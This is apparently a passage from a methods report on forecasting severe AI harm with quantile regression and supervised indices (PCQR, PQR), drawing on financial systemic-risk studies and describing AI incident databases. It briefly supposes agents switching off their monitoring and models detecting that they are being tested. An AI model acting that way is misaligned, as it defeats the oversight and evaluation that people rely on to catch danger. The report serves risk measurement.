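The fitted line normally passes exactly through two of the observations. At τ = 0.9 these tend to be among the more severe outcomes, so a small correction to one recorded incident can tilt the whole line. Lines fitted separately for different quantiles can also cross, which puts the predicted median above the predicted 0.9 quantile for some index values. A true median can't exceed the 0.9 quantile, so crossing usually means that the analyst has too few data or has extended the lines too far.

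### Testing the forecasts

A line that fits past harm well may still forecast badly. An out-of-sample test imitates the position of someone who has to make the forecast in advance:

1. Choose the outcome, the quantile and the forecast horizon.
2. Fit the quantile regression to data from before a certain date.
3. Use the latest index value to forecast the quantile of harm in the next period.
4. Record a rival forecast that ignores the index, namely the quantile of all harm observed up to that date.
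5. When the outcome is known, calculate the quantile loss of both forecasts, add the period to the data and repeat.

The index values must be the ones available at the time, not later revisions such as those of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The quantile R² summarises the comparison:

R² = 1 − (average loss with the index) / (average loss with the historical quantile).

A value of 0.1 means that the index reduced the loss by 10%. The following example covers four test periods and, for simplicity, keeps the historical 0.9 quantile fixed at 10. Index A gives good forecasts and Index B gives bad ones.

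| Actual harm | Forecast from A | Forecast from B | Loss, historical | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | | | 4.5 | 1.2 | 10.1 |

Index A has an R² of 1 − 1.2/4.5 = 0.73, and Index B has an R² of 1 − 10.1/4.5 = −1.24. Most of B's loss comes from the one severe period, when its forecast was far too low.

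The R² can't be negative on the data used for fitting, because the regression could always set the slope to zero and match the historical quantile. On new data, it can be. If the estimated slope mostly reflects chance, it adds noise to the forecast and makes it worse than a constant. When Giglio and colleagues put all their systemic risk measures into one quantile regression for American industrial production, the R² was 33% in sample and −58% out of sample.

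A positive R² can also be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average difference between the two losses across periods is further from zero than chance would explain. For Index A the differences are 0.4, 0.6, 1.8 and 0.5. Their average, 0.825, is 2.5 times its standard error of 0.33, but with only four periods this ratio would have to exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level, even if the differences followed a bell curve. Real tests also have to allow for similarity between neighbouring periods.

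Analysts can also check calibration, meaning whether about 90% of outcomes fall at or below the forecast 0.9 quantile. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a constant forecast can be well calibrated without distinguishing dangerous periods from safe ones.

A more extreme quantile is closer to the disasters of interest but leaves fewer outcomes beyond it. As a compromise, Giglio and colleagues mainly studied the 20th percentile of economic outcomes, and they found similar results at the 10th.

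### Comparing the tail with the median

An index might pass the out-of-sample test because it predicts harm of any severity. To check whether it is more strongly related to the tail, the analyst compares its slope at the 0.9 quantile with its slope at the median and tests whether the difference could be due to chance.

Giglio and colleagues did this for 22 measures and indices of systemic risk, using the lower tail of economic outcomes. Nineteen were more strongly related to the 20th percentile of industrial production shocks than to the median, and the difference was significant at the 5% level for 16 of them. A shock here is the part of growth that past growth does not predict. A one-standard-deviation rise in "turbulence", which compares the recent behaviour of financial firms' share returns with their longer-term pattern, lowered the median by 0.53 percentage points and the 20th percentile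 by 0.92.

But a strong difference between the slopes doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Marginal expected shortfall, which measures how sensitive individual banks are to trouble in the wider system, had the clearest difference, with a slope of −0.10 at the median and −0.63 at the 20th percentile. Yet its out-of-sample R² for forecasts of the 20th percentile from 1950 onwards was −0.5%, which means the forecasts were slightly worse than those made without any index.

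For AI, exposure can also produce a steeper slope in the tail. Suppose that doubling a model's use doubles the harm in every period. A median of $1 million then rises by $1 million, and a 0.9 quantile of $10 million rises by $10 million, although the model is no more dangerous per use. An index that only tracks popularity would therefore seem to predict the tail especially well. Measuring harm per unit of use removes this effect if harm is proportional to use.

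### When most outcomes are zero

Industrial production varies every month, whereas most AI models will cause no recorded severe harm in most periods. If 3% of model-quarters (one model observed for three months) have a severe incident and the rest have no harm, the 0.95 quantile of harm over all of them is zero. It is also zero for any group of models in which the quarterly probability of a severe incident is 5% or less.

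Suppose the index divides model-quarters into two halves, with probabilities of 1% and 5%, and every severe incident costs $100 million:

| Quantity | Low index | High index |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a severe incident | 1% | 5% |
| Average harm | $1 million | $5 million |
| 0.95 quantile | $0 | $0 |
| 0.99 quantile | $0 | $100 million |
| Average harm in a severe incident | $100 million | $100 million |
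| Average over the worst 5% of outcomes | $20 million | $100 million |

The index identifies models that are five times as likely as the others to cause a disaster, but the correct forecast of the 0.95 quantile of harm is zero for both groups. The historical quantile is also zero, so the quantile R² is zero. A quantile regression at 0.95 would not detect the index's predictive value, even with unlimited data. The groups differ at the 0.99 quantile, but estimating that quantile requires far more observations.

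**Modelling the probability of an event** avoids this problem. Logistic regression, for instance, assumes that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx,

where p is the probability that harm exceeds the threshold. If x is 0 for the low group and 1 for the high group, b is 1.65 in this example. The analyst can test such forecasts with log-loss instead of quantile loss. Forecasting 3% for every model-quarter gives an average log-loss of 0.135, while forecasting 1% and 5% for the two groups gives 0.127, an improvement of about 6%. The method uses every model-quarter, including those without incidents, but it treats a loss just above the threshold like a catastrophe.

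**Extreme value methods** describe how large the severe outcomes are. A common version assumes that, for harms above a high threshold u, the chance of exceeding it by more than z is

P(y > u + z | y > u) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. This formula, the generalised Pareto distribution, lets the analyst estimate the probability of events worse than any on record. The estimate depends heavily on ξ. With u and σ both at $100 million, the chance that a severe incident costs more than $1.1 billion is 2.8% if ξ is 0.5 and 9.1% if ξ is 1. If 3% of model-quarters have a severe incident, that is about one such disaster per 1,200 model-quarters or one per 370. A handful of incidents could not distinguish these two values of ξ.

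The choice of method may hardly matter when there is plenty of data. Giglio and colleagues computed one of their measures, the value-at-risk of financial firms, both with a Pareto distribution and without assuming one, and the results had a correlation above 99%. But even a wrong formula can fit well within the range of the data, and extrapolating beyond that range is riskier.

**Predicting the expected harm beyond a threshold** is more direct. The analyst can regress the size of severe incidents on the index, but only model-quarters with a severe incident contribute to the estimate, and the largest incidents can dominate it. In the example, this regression would show no relationship between the index and incident size, because severe incidents are equally harmful in both groups.

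The expected shortfall, which is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, does distinguish the groups. But when the 0.95 quantile is zero, the worst 5% contains all the harm, so the expected shortfall is the mean divided by 0.05. It then adds no information beyond average harm and is just as sensitive to a few huge losses.

When most outcomes are zero, a two-part model is a sensible default. One part predicts the probability of a severe incident, and the other predicts its expected size if one occurs. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm from severe incidents. If there are too few records to estimate the second part, the analyst can still test the first. Quantile regression remains useful where harm varies from period to period, as it may for frequent losses such as fraud, or for totals across many models.

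### The dispute over growth-at-risk

Economists disagree about whether an index that moves with the tail can also forecast it. Policy institutions in many countries monitor risks using growth-at-risk, the fifth percentile of the predicted distribution of GDP growth. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) found in *Vulnerable Growth* that when financial conditions worsen, the lower quantiles of American GDP growth fall while the upper quantiles stay fairly stable.

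The working paper of the same title, first issued in 2016, covers 1973 to 2015. Adrian and colleagues measured financial conditions with the National Financial Conditions Index, an unsupervised index of 105 measures of financial activity. They used this index and current GDP growth to predict GDP growth one and four quarters ahead.

The slopes for financial conditions differed greatly between quantiles, but those for current growth did not. A bell curve can produce this pattern, because worse financial conditions both lowered average growth and made it more variable. Suppose a one-unit deterioration lowers the mean by 0.8 percentage points and raises the standard deviation by 0.5 points. The fifth percentile then falls by 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 1.6 points, while at the 95th percentile the two effects almost cancel out. Adrian and colleagues also obtained their main result from a model of this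 kind.

They also made out-of-sample forecasts from 1993 onwards. Adding financial conditions to current growth often improved the forecasts and rarely made them worse. The forecasts for the lower quantiles were also well calibrated. However, the forecasts used final revised data, which forecasters would not have had at the time.

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They pointed out that financial and economic indicators deteriorate together in recessions, so a financial index may add no information beyond other economic data. To test this, they extracted one factor common to all the variables and a second, purely financial factor uncorrelated with the first. They compared predictions from GDP growth alone, GDP growth with the common factor, and GDP growth with both factors.

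In forecasts from 1984 to 2019, including the financial factor made almost no difference one quarter ahead and gave a very small advantage four quarters ahead. None of the models predicted the downturn in early 2008, and the predicted variance rose only after the recession had begun.

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also measured how precisely a model could estimate changes in the distribution of growth, using American data from 1975 to 2019. They could estimate changes in the mean fairly well, but not changes in the variance or asymmetry. The predicted average of the worst 5% of outcomes moved over time, but almost all of that movement disappeared once they subtracted the mean. They concluded that a probit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, would have produced essentially the same recession probabilities.

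A shortage of crises could explain this imprecision. By one classification, the United States had only two banking crises after 1980. The researchers therefore added 12 other developed countries, for a total of 99 country-years of banking crisis between 1980 and 2016. No financial variable was an important predictor in more than a handful of the 13 countries. But the researchers fitted the model to each country separately, so a crisis in one country did not make the estimates for another more precise. The international data also lacked a measure of corporate borrowing spreads. Amburgey and McCracken note that a 2022 paper by Adrian and others found evidence in other advanced economies comparable to the original American result.

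The COVID-19 recession gave mixed evidence. By 1 April 2020, models with financial variables predicted lower growth, while a model without them had hardly changed its forecast. But no model came close to predicting the size of the downturn. The financial signals also appeared only days before several American states took drastic measures.

Mark Gertler, in a comment published with Plagborg-Møller and colleagues' paper, suggested that different baselines could explain some of the disagreement. Adrian and colleagues tested whether financial conditions improve on predictions from GDP growth alone, while their critics tested whether they improve on predictions from a broad set of economic data. The stricter baseline suits an early-warning system, but Gertler cautioned that financial conditions could fail this test and still matter to the economy. For an AI index, a similarly strict baseline would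 include exposure, release date and general capability as well as the historical quantile of harm.

Gertler also described data on credit booms, defined as two consecutive years of above-average credit growth. A financial crisis followed 4.9% of booms and 2.8% of other periods. Booms raise the risk of a crisis considerably, but an alarm that sounded during every boom would be wrong about 95% of the time. An analyst who counted only harm from crises would find a 0.95 quantile of zero both for booms and for other periods.

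The original calculations seem to be sound. FORRT's *Vulnerable Growth*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2023 study by Cho and Rho that reproduced them. The entry describes the result as robust, although its summary classes the outcome as "mixed". Reproducing the calculations does not show whether financial conditions add anything to other economic data.

In a later reply, *Targeted financial conditions indices and growth-at-risk*, Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is the index, because one designed to summarise financial data need not be the best for predicting a particular quantile. They built separate indices for different quantiles from the series behind the National Financial Conditions Index, and report considerably better out-of-sample forecasts than with the original index. Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim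 in a revised version. Their regressions control for recent GDP growth but not for the broad economic factor that Plagborg-Møller and colleagues used, so they don't fully answer the earlier criticism. The weights of the new indices suggest that the tail and the centre have different predictors. Measures of credit and risk were more informative about the fifth percentile of growth, while measures of leverage (borrowing relative to assets or income) moved more closely with the median.

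## Fitting the index to the outcome it should predict

An analyst who has records of harm can use them to set the weights of an index, which is called supervised reduction. The simplest way is to enter all the scores in one quantile regression and estimate every weight at once. But with many scores and few severe outcomes, such a regression fits chance patterns in past data (overfitting) and then forecasts badly. Giglio and colleagues instead condensed their measures into one or two indices before forecasting. They proposed two methods, principal components quantile regression (PCQR) and partial quantile regression (PQR), and tested both on decades of economic data. The figures below come from their 2015 working paper. They published the final version in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2016.

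### The data and the factor model

Most of the 19 American measures describe the 20 largest financial firms. Some measure how far one firm's losses coincide with trouble in the whole system, while others measure share price volatility, borrowing or the cost of credit. One measure, CatFin, estimates the daily loss that these firms' shares exceed only 1% of the time in a given month.

The outcome is the total shock to industrial production over the next three months. The shock is the part of growth that past growth does not predict. The American data cover 1946 to 2011, although five of the measures begin in the 1960s or later. The British data start in 1978 and the EU data in 1994. Where a measure had no European version, the researchers used the American one in their indices.

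Most of the measures correlate only weakly with one another, which could mean they capture different kinds of stress or are noisy. A few nearly duplicate each other, such as CatFin and share-price volatility, which have a correlation of 0.90. Several also reached high levels when no recession followed.

Giglio and colleagues assumed the same structure as in the equations for evaluation scores and harm, with a subscript t for the period:

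xⱼₜ = λⱼfₜ + γⱼgₜ + eⱼₜ

Q(τ) of yₜ₊₁ = α + βfₜ

Here f is systemic risk that threatens the wider economy. The nuisance factor g could be financial stress that never spreads beyond the markets, or that the government contains in time.

### How the two methods work

PCQR has two steps:

1. **Extract components.** Standardise the measures and compute their first K principal components.
2. **Forecast.** Run a quantile regression of the next period's outcome on those K components.

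The first step doesn't use the outcome, so the components reflect g as well as f. The quantile regression then has to separate the two, which it can do only if K is large enough for the components to cover both.

PQR uses the outcome from the start and has three passes:

1. **Find a slope for each measure.** Run a separate quantile regression of the next period's outcome on each standardised measure, and record the slope bⱼ.
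2. **Calculate the index for each period.** Take the covariance, across the N measures, between their values in that period and their slopes:

   Iₜ = (1/N) Σⱼ (bⱼ − b̄)(xⱼₜ − x̄ₜ),

   where b̄ is the average slope and x̄ₜ is the average of the measures in period t.
3. **Forecast.** Run a quantile regression of the next period's outcome on Iₜ.

The index is high when the measures with the largest slopes are higher than the others. Multiplying out the formula gives each measure a weight of bⱼ − b̄, which is negative if the measure's slope is below average. PQR adapts partial least squares, an older method that builds an index to forecast the mean.

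PQR estimates its many slopes one at a time, so it doesn't have to divide predictive power among 19 correlated measures. For an out-of-sample test, the analyst repeats all three passes at every date, using only the data available by then.

### An example with four scores

Suppose a table has four standardised scores. The first three come from similar tests of knowledge and correlate at 0.8 with each other. The fourth comes from a test of whether an agent switches off its monitoring, and it is unrelated to the other three. Only the fourth affects severe harm, and each additional unit raises the 0.9 quantile of harm by $2 million.

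The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2.6, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The first principal component gives equal weight to the three knowledge tests and none to the fourth test. It accounts for 2.6/4 = 65% of the variance but does not predict severe harm. The second component is the fourth test's score, which accounts for 25% of the variance. PCQR therefore cannot predict severe harm with only the first component, even with unlimited data, but it can with both.

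PQR finds the right test in its first pass. With enough data, the slopes are 0, 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 0.5, so the weights in the second pass are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, all divided by 4. The table shows these weights applied to four imaginary models.

| Model | Each knowledge test | Monitoring test | Effect on 0.9 quantile | PQR index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +$2 million | 0.375 |
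| B | 1 | 1 | +$2 million | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | none | 0.375 |
| D | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Models A and B are equally dangerous, but B has the same index value as the harmless Model D. The reason is that the covariance step compares the fourth score with the model's average over all four tests, and B's average is high. Up to a constant, the index is 3x₄ − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃). The sum in brackets has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8, so the correlation between the index and the fourth score is

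3/√(9 + 7.8) = 0.73.

Adding more tests barely helps if they resemble the first three. The correlation would be 0.74 with 39 such knowledge tests, compared with 0.99 for 39 tests unrelated to one another, because the average of the unrelated tests would be close to zero for every model.

The index also depends on the direction of scoring. If the tester reversed the scale of one knowledge test, the correlation would rise from 0.73 to 0.93, although the scores would contain the same information. PCQR's forecasts would not change.

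Subtracting the average removes any nuisance factor that affects all the scores equally. If a model detects that it is being tested and this raises every score by one unit, its PQR index stays the same. But subtraction can also cancel out differences in danger. If all the tests measured danger equally well, their slopes would be identical and the index would be zero for every model. PQR therefore needs tests that differ in how strongly they relate to harm.

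### What the theorems require

Giglio and colleagues proved that both methods are consistent, meaning that the forecast quantile approaches the true one as the number of measures N and the number of periods T both increase without limit. The error shrinks at least as fast as the larger of 1/√N and 1/√T, so quadrupling both numbers halves this bound. With only 16 measures, the bound cannot fall below the level set by 1/√16, no matter how many years of data the analyst collects.

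The proofs also rest on several assumptions about the measures:

- Each factor affects a substantial share of them.
- Their individual errors are at most weakly related to one another.
- For PCQR, the analyst uses as many components as there are factors, including nuisance factors.
- For PQR, the individual errors are fully independent, and how strongly a measure responds to f is unrelated to how strongly it responds to g.
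- Also for PQR, the nuisance factor and its effects on the measures have symmetric distributions, so that about as many measures fall with it as rise.

The four-score example breaks several of these assumptions. Only one score responds to the danger, and the other three respond to the nuisance factor instead. An index of AI danger could easily have the same problem, because a rare danger may have only one test.

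The researchers also simulated data with one relevant factor and one nuisance factor. The relevant factor moved the whole distribution of outcomes in one version and changed only its spread in another. They then measured the correlation between the forecast and the true 0.1 quantile.

| Number of measures (and of periods) | PCQR, whole distribution | PQR, whole distribution | PCQR, spread only | PQR, spread only |
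|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

PCQR did at least as well as PQR in every case, but it was given the correct number of components, which an analyst with real data would not know. Both methods forecast the quantile less accurately when the factor changed only the spread. An index of tail risk is most useful in that case, because a regression on the mean would not detect the factor's effect. The smallest simulation had 50 measures, whereas the real study had at most 19. Giglio and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very many and treat the method's performance on their data as an empirical question.

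### Why the 20th percentile

The sample from 1946 to 2011 contains 264 quarters. The number of quarters in the tail depends on where the analyst draws the line:

| Percentile of production shocks | Quarters below it |
|---|---|
| 20th | about 53 |
| 10th | about 26 |
| 5th | about 13 |
| 1st | about 3 |

Giglio and colleagues compromised on the 20th percentile because of these counts. Quarters in the worst fifth occur once every 15 months on average, so their main results concern bad quarters in general, most of which were not financial crises.

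At the 10th percentile, PQR reduced the quantile loss by 5.1% in American forecasts from 1950 onwards, 16.5% from 1976 and 15.5% from 1990. The study did not test the 1st percentile, which would be closer to the disasters that concern AI safety.

### How well the indices forecast

The next table shows the out-of-sample R², in per cent, for the 20th percentile. A positive figure means the forecast beat the historical quantile. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not test the significance of the regression with all the measures.

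| Method | US from 1950 | US from 1976 | US from 1990 | UK from 1990 | EU from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measures at once | −58.2 | −36.9 | 7.1 | −24.3 | 2.5 |
| Plain average | −2.3 | −3.8 | −11.4 | −8.8 | −1.3 |
| PCQR, one component | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.7 † | 13.1 † |
| PCQR, two components | 2.7 | 7.5 † | 10.6 † | 1.1 | 11.2 † |
| PQR | 6.4 † | 13.0 † | 15.0 † | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| CatFin alone | 5.7 † | 13.3 † | 17.8 † | 4.9 † | 12.1 † |

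The regression with all the measures fitted past data better than any other method in the US, the UK (in-sample R² of 24%) and the EU (41%), but it failed in three of the five out-of-sample tests. It did worst on forecasts from 1950, when it had only four years of data to estimate more than a dozen weights. By 1990, with 44 years of data, it did slightly better than the historical quantile.

The plain average did not predict bad outcomes anywhere. In the US it did predict the median outcome, with significant gains of 1.2% to 5.3%, so an index that predicts ordinary outcomes may not predict bad ones.

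PQR improved the forecasts by 6% to 15% in the US and by 1% to 5% in the UK and EU. The working paper's text describes PQR's performance as significant in every region, but its table shows significant results only for the US. In Europe, PCQR with a single component did better than PQR.

CatFin alone beat PQR in four of the five tests. This comparison is somewhat unfair to PQR, because a forecaster in 1976 would have had to pick CatFin out of many measures without seeing the results, and most of the others did worse. But CatFin was significant in all five tests, so luck is unlikely to explain its success. Analysts who build a combined index should therefore check whether it outperforms its best component.

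Predictive value also depended on which firms a measure covered. The volatility of financial firms' shares improved forecasts of the 20th percentile by 5.2%, while the same calculation for non-financial firms made them 0.7% worse. Measures calculated the same way can differ greatly in predictive value, and this is hard to discover without data on the outcome.

The results also varied with the choice of outcome. For the Chicago Fed National Activity Index, a broad measure of the American economy, PQR's gain was 3.7% and not significant. The gain from turbulence alone, the measure of unusual movements in financial firms' shares, was 7.7%.

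The researchers also checked whether the American results depended on the 2007–2009 crisis. When they left out the data after 2007, PQR still improved the forecasts by 5% to 13%, but PCQR no longer helped significantly. In a separate check, they replaced the revised production figures with those available at the time. The tables for these two checks contain identical out-of-sample figures for every measure, although the data differ. At least one table is therefore probably a mistaken copy, and neither check is reliable until someone repeats it.

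Leaving out the crisis would not fully remove hindsight, because economists proposed many of the 19 measures after 2007, when they already knew what kind of crisis they wanted to detect. An out-of-sample test keeps later information out of the weights, but not out of the choice of measures.

### The tail, the median and the policy response

PQR generally did not predict the median. Its R² was negative in four of the five tests and a significant 5.5% in the other, for the US from 1990. It also failed to predict the 80th percentile, so it did not help forecast unusually good quarters. In sample, the PQR index had a larger effect on the lower tail than on the median, as did most of the single measures. A rise of one standard deviation in the index lowered the median by 0.31 percentage points and the 20th percentile by 0.62.

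The indices also predicted interest-rate cuts. Giglio and colleagues used the PQR index, financial volatility and turbulence to forecast changes in the federal funds rate, the overnight lending rate the Federal Reserve uses to conduct monetary policy. In forecasts from 1960 onwards, the PQR index reduced the loss for the 20th percentile of changes, which represents large cuts, by 6.6%. The other two measures reduced it by 4.5% and 3.1%. All three results are significant only at the 10% level.

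This matters because a successful response would make a good index look useless. If the Federal Reserve had cut rates whenever systemic risk rose, and if the cuts had prevented every downturn, the data would show no link between risk and downturns. The researchers therefore interpret their results as the relationship that remained after policymakers had reacted. (Safeguards on AI models can hide a real danger in the same way.)

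### Later tests in finance

In *Systemic Risk Measures*, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024) studied American financial firms from 1927 to 2023. They tested whether individual measures based on share prices, rather than a combined index, could predict which firms would suffer most in a period of stress. Their data cover many firms in each period, whereas Giglio and colleagues had one economy per region.

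They had data on 51 bank failures among 1,131 institutions for the years since 1959. They measured how well each predictor separated banks that failed within a year from the rest, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor | AUC |
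|---|---|
| Marginal expected shortfall | 0.65 |
| Book equity relative to assets | 0.82 |
| Market leverage | 0.89 |
| SRISK relative to market value | 0.91 |

SRISK combines a version of marginal expected shortfall with a firm's debts and market value to estimate how much capital the firm would lack after a 40% fall in the stock market. It had the highest AUC, but leverage, its simplest component, did almost as well alone and so accounted for most of its predictive power. In a separate comparison, adding marginal expected shortfall and market leverage to an existing model based mainly on banks' accounts raised its AUC from 0.84 to 0.90. These figures come from models fitted to the whole sample, so they don't measure out-of-sample accuracy.

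The risk measures were worse at predicting how volatile a firm's shares would be in a period of stress. Firm size and capital explained 3% of the variation, and adding the best combination of risk measures raised this to 6%. Adding which crisis it was, instead of the risk measures, raised it to 26%. Acharya and colleagues thus found real differences between firms, but the circumstances of each crisis explained much more of the variation.

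The most direct test of PQR comes from the work on targeted financial conditions indices, which Eguren-Martin and colleagues first issued in 2024 as a Bank of England working paper. They start from the principal components of more than 100 financial series and search for the mixture that best predicts a chosen quantile. With two uncorrelated components c₁ and c₂, every possible mixture has the form

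cos(θ)c₁ + sin(θ)c₂.

A computer tries different angles θ, runs a quantile regression for each, and keeps the angle with the lowest quantile loss. In the four-score example, θ = 90° selects the second component, which is the score that matters.

In the 2026 version, Eguren-Martin and colleagues compared how well four indices predicted US GDP growth from 1999 to 2019. The table shows how much higher the average loss was for each of the other indices than for the targeted index. The loss gives most weight to the lower quantiles.

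| Index | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 2% | 15% |
| National Financial Conditions Index | 4% | 18% |
| PQR | 19% | 41% |

PQR came last, behind two indices built without using GDP growth. This is surprising because the consistency theorem implies that PQR should work well with large numbers of measures, and this test had over five times as many as the original study. PQR's growth forecasts also tended to be too high, which is the more dangerous error in a warning system.

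Eguren-Martin and colleagues conjecture that their method does better because it discards the smaller components before looking at the outcome. They cap the number of components at 15% of the number of series, which filters out much of the noise specific to individual series. PQR has no such filter, so it can give weight to a noisy series that matched past downturns by chance. However, the filter may also discard a danger that appears in only one test, because that danger may form a small component. The comparison also comes from the developers of the winning method and covers only two American recessions.

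A test on Italian data shows that such forecasts are hard to use even with simpler methods. *Financial conditions and growth at risk in Italy* (2019) used a broad range of financial indicators to forecast the lower tail of growth around the years 2008 to 2012. The models partly predicted the slowdowns after 2008, but their forecasts were volatile, varied in quality between indicators and horizons, and tended to exaggerate the probability of a recession.

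These studies support supervised reduction in general more than they support PQR in particular. *Specification choices in quantile regression for empirical macroeconomics* lists PQR as one of several forms of shrinkage, which constrains a model so that it fits less noise. An analyst with enough data could compare several of these methods out of sample.

### Applying the method to AI

Each part of the financial model has a counterpart in AI:

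| Symbol | In the financial study | In an index of AI danger |
|---|---|---|
| y | shock to industrial production in the next quarter | harm in the next period, per unit of use |
| xⱼ | a measure of systemic risk | an evaluation score |
| f | systemic risk that threatens the economy | whatever makes a model likely to cause severe harm |
| g | financial stress that stays within the markets | a nuisance factor, such as skill at a test format |
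| eⱼ | error in one measure | error in one evaluation, such as a faulty judge |
| N | up to 19 measures | the number of evaluations |
| T | the number of periods | the number of model-periods |
| τ | 0.2, for the lower tail | 0.8 or higher, for the upper tail |

The correspondence is weakest for T. Financial measures all have new values each month, but an AI model's scores may stay the same between its release and withdrawal. Observing the model for longer then adds outcomes but no new scores. Models from one developer also resemble each other, so 100 model-quarters contain less information than 100 independent observations. The bank data that Acharya and colleagues used are a closer parallel because they cover many firms, each over several periods.

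Missing scores are another obstacle. PCQR needs every score for every model. PQR can estimate each slope from the models that have that score, but its second pass still requires comparable sets of scores across models. In the four-score example, a model without a monitoring-test score would have only scores with a slope of zero, so its index would be zero however dangerous it was.

PQR also fails when severe harm is so rare that the chosen quantile is zero whatever the scores are. The first pass then gives a slope of zero for every evaluation, and the index is zero for every model. The theorems do not cover this case because they assume outcomes that vary continuously. An analyst could keep the three passes but replace each quantile regression with a logistic regression for the probability of severe harm. This would avoid the zeros, but Giglio and colleagues' proofs would not apply to this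 version.

Literature searches found no published study that uses PCQR or PQR to fit AI evaluation scores to recorded harm. Huang and colleagues compared their loss-of-control score with simulated failures, but they fixed its formula in advance instead of fitting it to those failures.

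## What records of AI incidents contain

Fitting an index to harm requires the outcome y, the total harm each model caused in each period. A database could supply y if every entry listed the model involved, the date of the harm and its size, and if someone also recorded how much people used each model. The main public databases exist to document alleged harms and inform policy, and they only partly meet these requirements.

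### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Databases agree that an AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, but they differ in how they treat events that almost caused harm. The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, includes them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

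The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves the word "incident" for events that cause actual harm. It uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

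The table shows how the two main databases would probably classify four events involving a factory robot.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The robot injures a worker | incident | incident |
| A worker cuts the power just before an injury | incident (near harm) | hazard |
| The robot detects its own fault and stops | usually not an incident | possibly a hazard |
| An engineer finds a fault that could cause injuries | issue | hazard |

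The AI Incident Database includes a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. When a built-in safeguard works as designed, there is usually no incident to record. The entries therefore reflect the danger that remained after such safeguards, not how often they were needed.

The OECD also defines two levels of severity. Serious incidents include any that cause a death or seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. Neither definition has a numerical threshold, and Perset and Aranda expect countries to judge seriousness differently. The analyst therefore still has to choose the threshold u for tail harm.

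### How entries arise

The AI Incident Database relies on people who send in reports, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of those contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some search for them. Editors then group all reports of the same event into one entry.

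The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They also write each entry's summary and rate its severity, using three of the articles about it. The overview puts the number of new entries at about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another.

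The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. It does not collect its own incidents, so agreement between the two does not confirm either. Mengesha and colleagues think that even the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on largely overlapping news sources.

| Database | Who classifies the entries | Size in the first half of 2026 |
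|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | human editors | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| MIT tracker | language models | 1,498 incidents |

All three have grown since. The MIT tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and the OECD monitor lists about 19,500 incidents and hazards.

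Many of these entries do not involve the models that developers now evaluate. The first three in the AI Incident Database date from 2015 and 2018, and the people harmed were children, warehouse workers, and airline passengers and crew. About half of all reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*. A victim of a voice-cloning scam rarely knows which program produced the voice.

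It is unclear how many entries name a specific model. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add the product or model "when known", but editors revising older entries don't have to research it. Entries also list the alleged developer, but that isn't enough to match an incident to a row of the score table, because one developer may have a dozen models in use at once.

### Which harms get recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a database:

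1. The harm occurs and someone can detect it.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. A record of it is created and survives.
4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The event fits the database's definition.

Small differences at each filter compound into large differences in coverage. If one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters, 26% of such incidents are recorded (0.8⁶), compared with fewer than 2% for a kind that has a 50% chance each time.

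The incidents most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and clearly related to AI, with an individual English-speaking victim who has the means to complain. Harm that is slow or spread over many people often goes unrecorded, as when a credit-scoring system penalises the residents of certain postcodes. Mengesha and colleagues also say that governments may suppress reports of terrorism for national security reasons. This gap matters for tail harm because an index should warn of events such as an attempted attack with a biological weapon.

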